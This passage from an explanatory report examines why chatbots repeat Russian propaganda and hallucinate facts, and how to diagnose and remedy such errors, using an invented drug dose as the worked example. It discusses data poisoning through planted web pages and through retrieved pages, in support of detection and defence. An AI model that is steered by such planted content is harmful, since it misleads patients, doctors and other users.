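| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 false claims, some well known and some obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics related to the war | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
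| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in known data voids | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives | Agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |

These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids and 2% of other answers. If one question in a hundred concerns a void, its overall rate is 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.7%. If half the questions do, its rate is 36%. An audit built from obscure claims shows how badly a chatbot can fail, while one built from ordinary questions better estimates how often users will encounter false claims.

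The type of product also matters. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Evidence about training data

Researchers have to test a model without web search to find out whether it has learned propaganda. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced the rest of the article almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. But a model that can recite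 an article won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact when asked about them.

The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta filters its training data, so a page in the archive doesn't necessarily reach the model. Pages from a network of Chinese public relations firms were mostly empty in the archive, because their text loaded only when a browser ran a script, which Common Crawl's program doesn't do.

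DFRLab couldn't test for Pravda articles in this way, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of them. DFRLab's conclusion that the archived articles will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore too confident. The 40,000 articles equal about 0.002% of the pages in one monthly crawl. That may be enough to affect responses on topics with little other coverage, but nobody can tell from the archive alone how many of the articles will get through developers' filters.

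An Estonian benchmark tests more broadly what models have learned. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that 60 models were asked 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives, in three languages. The models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's ended up in the bottom third. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, which could have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grading. The results show that models differ in how well they resist propaganda without web search, but they don't show why, since a model may go along with a misleading question without having learned the claim.

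State media can also influence training without targeting AI. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes research in *Nature* on how government control of the media, particularly in China, can affect what models write. RT's biological weapons story was probably aimed at human readers too. If so, a model that repeats the story is reproducing a falsehood, but nobody poisoned its data to make it do so.

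### Blocking sources and filling gaps

If false claims come from training data, developers can screen the data before training. The team behind TildeOpen, an open multilingual model, excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. To justify this, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, though this is mostly evidence about search rather than training data. Screening is still a sensible precaution because removing a claim from a trained model is difficult. But excluding a list of sites won't remove every copy of their claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, and a developer who excludes those sites will probably still train on Wikipedia.

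If the claims come from search, a chatbot's operator can block the sites immediately, without retraining the model. Maristany de las Casas recommends blocking Russian state sources or labelling them clearly. Blocking removes the links, but it may not change the answers. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda, yet Sadeghi found that they still repeated Russian claims, now citing other unreliable sites. In GDI's test, blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. This result would be expected in a data void, where reliable sources are still missing after the unreliable ones are blocked.

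Alyukov and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on warnings and better coverage. Search engines already show warning banners for some searches with few reliable results, and could pass these warnings to chatbots. They could also work with news organisations to publish reliable information on neglected topics before false claims take hold. This would help whether or not anyone had created the void on purpose, but journalists can't anticipate every invented story.

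NewsGuard's product combines both approaches. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that blocks unreliable publishers and, when a question matches a known false claim, gives the model an article debunking it. On 30 prompts about Russian claims, ten leading chatbots repeated the claim 20% of the time, and NewsGuard's system never did. The company sells these data. It tested the system on claims it had already debunked, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. It also didn't report how much each filter contributed. GDI's experience with blocking suggests that the debunking articles may account for most of the improvement.

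When no reliable article exists, a chatbot can still report the lack of evidence. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Blocking Russian sources would have hidden the claim from users who wanted to know what Russia was saying.

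## How to find the cause of a false answer and choose a remedy

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot for the daily dose of norvexal, an invented drug, for an adult with kidney disease, and the chatbot answers 50 mg. The label recommends 50 mg for most adults but 60% less, or 20 mg, for patients with kidney disease. The answer is a hallucination because the chatbot states something false as fact, but it could have any of several causes.

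| Possible cause | How it could lead to 50 mg |
|---|---|
| Fact never seen | The training data didn't include the kidney dose, so the model guessed |
| Fact seen but not retained | The kidney dose appeared too few times for the model to learn it |
| Rule not learned | The model knows about the 60% reduction but gets the calculation wrong |
| Memorised answer | The model repeats the standard dose, which it has seen thousands of times |
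| Outdated or mistaken text | An old label gave 50 mg for everyone |
| Data poisoning | Someone planted pages that call 50 mg safe in kidney disease |
| Bad or misread page | The chatbot found a false page, or misread a correct one |
| Forgetting | The hospital fine-tuned the model on new drugs, and it lost this fact |

### Supplying the correct text

The easiest first step is to check the chatbot's links. If one leads to a page that recommends 50 mg, the chatbot may have copied the error, but it may also have learned the wrong dose in training and then found a page that matched. Asking again with web search turned off helps to tell these apart. If the answer is still 50 mg, the page can't be the only cause.

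The next step is to paste the relevant paragraph of the label into the question. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) used this method to test 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as vaccine schedules and the conditions for subsidised medicines. Each model answered each question twice, once with the text of the rule and once without it. In 791 cases, a model got at least one of the two answers wrong. It was right only with the rule in 684 of these cases, wrong both times in 81, and right only without the rule in 26. One general practitioner wrote all the answer keys and nobody has independently reviewed them, but a few faulty keys wouldn't change such a one-sided result.

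If the label changes the chatbot's answer to 20 mg, the model can do the calculation but has trouble recalling the rule. As Epstein points out, this doesn't show whether a model had learned an older version of the rule or none at all. The wrong answer may help identify the cause. On a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, models gave the rule for the general population, an older rule or another country's rule. The chatbot's 50 mg also matches the standard dose, which suggests a memorised or outdated answer, although a guess could produce the same number.

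### Asking the same question again

Asking the model the same question several times can help identify a guess, because a guess often changes from one attempt to the next, while a well-learned answer usually doesn't. Search should be off during this test, because different search results can also change the answer. The temperature should be above zero, or the model will nearly always pick the same tokens.

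Comparing the answers word for word would exaggerate the variation, since "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams once a day" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Ten answers that all mean 50 mg give a semantic entropy of 0. Nine that mean 50 mg and one that means 20 mg give 0.33, and ten different doses give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model hasn't learned the dose.

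Researchers usually rate such detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B on short trivia questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.48 to 0.62 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven other sets of questions. Because the studies used different models and different questions, the lower scores don't show that newer models are harder to check this way.

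The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses consistent errors. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, all its answers fall into a single group and the semantic entropy is zero. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, this happened for between 39% and 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the question set. The probabilities of individual tokens sometimes show doubt in these cases, but between 21% and 56% of the single-group hallucinations looked more certain by this measure than a typical correct answer.

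Pawar and colleagues group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which may miss differences in numbers because two sentences that differ only in a number can have very similar embeddings. This may explain why standard semantic entropy did no better than chance when GPT-5.4 read handwritten cheques, while a version that kept small differences between answers reached 0.77. For doses, extracting the numbers and comparing them directly would be safer.

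Suppose nine of the chatbot's ten answers are 50 mg. The model is then probably not guessing at random, but it may still not know the kidney dose and give the standard one each time. Some small models behaved like this when they answered "1" to nearly every letter-counting question.

### Asking unrelated models

If models from other companies answer 20 mg, the fault is probably in this model, its fine-tuning or the pages it retrieved. If they also answer 50 mg, all the models may have learned the error from the same source. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) combines the two kinds of repetition by pooling answers from several models and calculating the entropy of the pool.

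Agreement between models is more surprising when many wrong answers are plausible. If three other models guess among ten equally likely doses, all three will say 50 mg one time in a thousand. If each has a 50% chance of falling back on the standard dose, all three will give that dose one time in eight.

Agreement between models also doesn't show whether a false claim was planted or was an honest mistake. Many developers train on the same public web pages, so one false page can affect several of their models. The models may also agree because they all learned the same outdated label that was correct when written.

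### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model is making something up:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe needs only one answer, unlike semantic entropy, which needs several.

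Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. To label the training examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 check each detail on the web. Their best probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which also involved small changes to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on medical questions of a kind not in its training data, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. With false alarms allowed on 10% of correct details, the probe caught 71% of the false ones.

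The probe isn't accurate enough to block answers automatically. If 5% of the details in a set of answers are false, only about 27% of its alerts will be correct. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

The norvexal error is also harder to detect than an invented name, because the drug exists in the example and 50 mg is a normal dose. Only the link to kidney disease is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to detecting false relationships between real things.

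*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of false answers. A model may answer that an obscure person was born in Portland when it has learned nothing about her, or that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city's often appear together in its training data. The researchers blocked the model from using the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the false answer came from something the model had learned about that person.

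| AUROC for Llama 3 8B | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from learned associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Activations therefore seem to reflect whether a model is recalling an answer more than whether the answer is true. In diagnosis, a weak sign of recall suggests that the chatbot never learned the kidney dose, whereas a strong one suggests that the answer was memorised, outdated or planted. Activations can't distinguish between those three causes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar limit in models trained on data with misleading correlations. Probes failed to detect these models' confident errors, and training the models to refuse didn't prevent them.

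Some published detection scores are also too high. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows that four of six popular tests put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of them, a program that only compared wording scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on that test, but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. On another test with freely written answers, the two best probes scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for wording alone.

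The same probes did no better than chance on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary between answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a hospital shouldn't rely on a probe to check whether its chatbot's answer matches a label.

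### Searching the training data

A developer with access to the training data can search it for the false dose. The Allen Institute for AI offers such a search, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), for its open OLMo models. It finds passages of an answer that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. To look up phrases, it uses a prepared index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, much like a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. This takes around 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

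Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The phrase "50 mg daily" probably appears on thousands of pages about other drugs. A search can also miss the real source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace had trouble identifying the source of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables.

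How often a phrase appears in training data is also a poor guide to its truth. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted phrases in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train an open model. Answers were somewhat more likely to be true when the question's wording was common (AUROC of about 0.6). But very common answers were often false, perhaps because the model fell back on stock phrases. The standard dose given for norvexal could be an error of this type.

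Influence functions offer a way to look for causes instead of matching words. They estimate how much a training document z affected the model's loss on an answer z′:

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the loss on a text. The Hessian, H, describes how that gradient changes as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. The influence is high when learning the document would also make the answer more likely. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

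Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models whose training data they controlled. They removed sentences that linked two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and retrained the model to see which facts it no longer got right. They then checked whether influence functions would have identified the removed sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences stated both halves of the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half. A search for the source of the norvexal error might therefore return many pages that mention the drug but not its dose in kidney disease.

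On facts that Wikipedia covered, removing the sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models could often give the right answer from indirect evidence. Deleting every page that states the false dose might likewise leave the chatbot's answer unchanged.

Studies conflict on whether influence methods work better than ordinary keyword search. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the tests differ in too many ways for anyone to tell why the results conflict. In *DATE-LM* (2025), influence methods did better after the researchers removed the advantage that keyword search gets from shared wording. Keyword search takes less compute and is a sensible first step. If it finds a suspicious group of pages, the developer still has to investigate who wrote them before calling the case data poisoning.

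### Testing training facts, new wordings and older versions

To check for underfitting, a developer can ask the model about 200 doses that appear in its training data. Many errors on these would suggest that the model needs more training or more capacity. If it gets only the rare doses wrong, they probably appeared too few times. Overfitting is more likely if versions saved earlier in training did better on new questions than the final version.

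Asking for intermediate steps can show where an answer goes wrong. The doctor could ask for the standard dose, then the adjustment for kidney disease, and then the result. If the chatbot now reaches 20 mg, it had the necessary facts but didn't combine them. However, the request may have helped by hinting that an adjustment exists.

Rewording the question tests whether the error depends on a familiar phrase. For example, one could describe the patient's blood results without using the words "kidney disease". If the answer changes to 20 mg, that suggests the old wording triggered a memorised answer. An unchanged answer is less informative, because a model may repeat a planted or outdated claim however the question is worded.

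Rewording the question as well as sampling repeated answers can improve detection. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports an AUROC of up to 0.887, though most of the improvement came from grouping the answers better. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.60. Adding signals such as how stable the answers are when the question is reworded and how consistent the model's reasoning is raised the score to 0.81.

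If the hospital kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, it can ask each version the question ten times. If the old version answered correctly nine times and the new version only once, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning caused the error. A single correct answer from the old version could be luck. The comparison can't show whether the model forgot the answer or learned the error from poisoned fine-tuning data, so the hospital would also need to search that data for norvexal. For a commercial chatbot, a change between versions might come from its search system or its instructions instead of the model.

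### How well retrieval works

Retrieval is the most widely useful remedy because it can supply a fact the model never learned or has forgotten. In Epstein's test, giving models the correct rule fixed 89% of the errors they had made without it. But the models received exactly the right paragraph, which a real system has to find first.

Current search is usually good enough for easy questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with extended reasoning and web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room to improve.

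Fan and colleagues wrote a harder test of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and checked whether the sources that models cited supported their claims. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed without web search, and about 30% with it. Some of the failed claims may have been true but badly sourced, and newer models probably do better. Still, a model can find the right source and give an inaccurate answer. One model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the real SimpleQA paper, which says the answers shouldn't change over time.

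Poor retrieval can make a model less accurate. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts found that only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and that 31% of questions produced no relevant passage. Adding the retrieved passages lowered the share of factually correct answers by up to six percentage points. By contrast, in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search consistently helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct false statements. Weaker models gained the most, but some still did worse with search than the best models without it.

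Retrieval also can't provide an answer that doesn't exist. Epstein included five immunisation questions on which the official guideline makes no recommendation, and 82% of the models' answers to them gave one anyway. If the norvexal label didn't mention kidney disease, the chatbot would have to report that instead of choosing a dose.

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by limiting the chatbot's search to current drug labels. This would keep it from relying on a propaganda site or an old forum post, though it could still misread the label.

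### Which remedy suits which cause

The table compares five general remedies. "Looser fit" means early stopping, regularisation and other ways to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Some entries are inferences from how an error arises, because nobody has tested every remedy on every cause.

| Cause | Retrieval from a good source | Abstention | More repetition or practice | Cleaning or filtering the data | Looser fit |
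|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never seen | Works | Works, but gives no answer | No help, and may add errors | No help | No help |
| Fact seen but not retained | Works | Works, but gives no answer | Works | Mixed: pruning helps some facts and loses others | Harmful |
| Rule not learned | Little help if the question contains all the facts | Avoids the error only | Works | No help | Harmful |
| Memorised answer | May return the same familiar answer | Little help | Harmful if it repeats the same text | Removing copies probably helps | Probably helps |
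| False claim in training data | Mixed | Little help | Harmful if it repeats the claim | Works if it finds the claim | No help |
| Bad retrieved page | Replacing the source works | Works if the chatbot reports weak evidence | Little help | No help | No help |
| Forgetting after fine-tuning | Works | Partly works | Old facts help, new ones do harm | Works, but leaves out new facts | Early stopping works, but leaves new facts unlearned |

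More specific remedies are often better. A calculator or short program can reliably calculate a 60% reduction from 50 mg. Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Comparing the answer with a medical database can catch a false dose whatever its cause, if the database is correct and covers the drug.

The entries for abstention depend on whether the model shows any sign of uncertainty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that it had answered wrongly for lack of knowledge. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where a learned association had caused a wrong answer and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly. So the training did no better than random refusal at separating errors like the Chicago birthplace from correct answers.

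### When remedies conflict

Repetition helps a model retain a dose that rarely appears in its training data, but copies of the same page make it more likely to recite the text. Developers can reduce this conflict by removing exact copies while keeping independent descriptions of the same fact. If the kidney dose appears on only one page, a developer could add several differently worded statements of it. This approach wouldn't protect against planted text, because an attacker can also vary the wording.

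Retrieval fixes gaps in a model's knowledge but also lets attackers mislead the model through the pages it retrieves. A false page can do this if it appears in the search results when someone asks a question, even if it would not pass the developer's training-data filters or outweigh other text on the subject. The operator can at least block the page immediately.

Early stopping protects old facts but leaves most of the new ones unlearned. If the hospital wants the model to learn about new drugs, it must use self-distillation or retrieval, or accept some forgetting.

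Detection involves a similar trade-off. Obeso and colleagues had a model stop and answer "I don't know" whenever their probe detected a likely hallucination. The remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. A hospital might accept that loss for questions about doses but not for questions about opening hours.

### More than one cause

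The norvexal error could easily have two causes. Suppose the training data mention the standard dose (50 mg) 5,000 times and the kidney dose (20 mg) twice. The model hasn't retained the rare dose, and it gives the common one instead. Removing some of the 5,000 mentions might make the chatbot less confident about 50 mg but wouldn't teach it to answer 20 mg. Adding more mentions of the kidney dose to the data, or retrieving it, would supply the missing fact.

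An attacker could exploit the same gap, since ten planted pages recommending 50 mg in kidney disease would outnumber the only two correct statements. Deleting those pages would be necessary, but without a better source the model might still give the standard dose.

Changing one thing at a time helps separate the causes. The hospital could test the model with and without search and before and after fine-tuning, and could compare small training runs with and without the suspicious pages. A remedy that works doesn't prove the diagnosis, though. With the label in the prompt, the model may answer 20 mg whether it never learned the dose, forgot it or learned a planted one.

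### When the training data are secret

Most users can't search a commercial model's training data, and some don't know which model they are using. Epstein, a practising doctor, notes that companies selling clinical software rarely tell medical practices which model it contains. A hospital can at least ask the supplier for the model's name and version, and for notice of any changes. The hospital should also record the chatbot's answers and the pages it retrieved, because the same question may produce different results a week later.

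If the false claim first appeared online after the model's training cutoff, the model must have found it through search or made it up. Having the model continue a suspicious article, as DFRLab did, can reveal that it trained on the text. A model that can't continue the article may still have trained on it, since a model can learn a claim without memorising the page.

Outsiders can also repeat questions and compare models, but some companies limit other methods. Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of only one token at each step from GPT-5.4, so they couldn't examine the alternatives. Outsiders normally can't see a commercial model's activations. An open model may serve as a substitute, because Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could detect invented details in another model's text almost as well as in the first model's own text. They tested this only on five open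 models.

Liu and colleagues point out that their search works for any model if the company running it has the full training data, so the developer could use the search without publishing that data. The hospital could report the norvexal answer and ask the developer to search for its source. While the hospital waits, it can have the chatbot show the current label and direct questions about kidney disease to a pharmacist.
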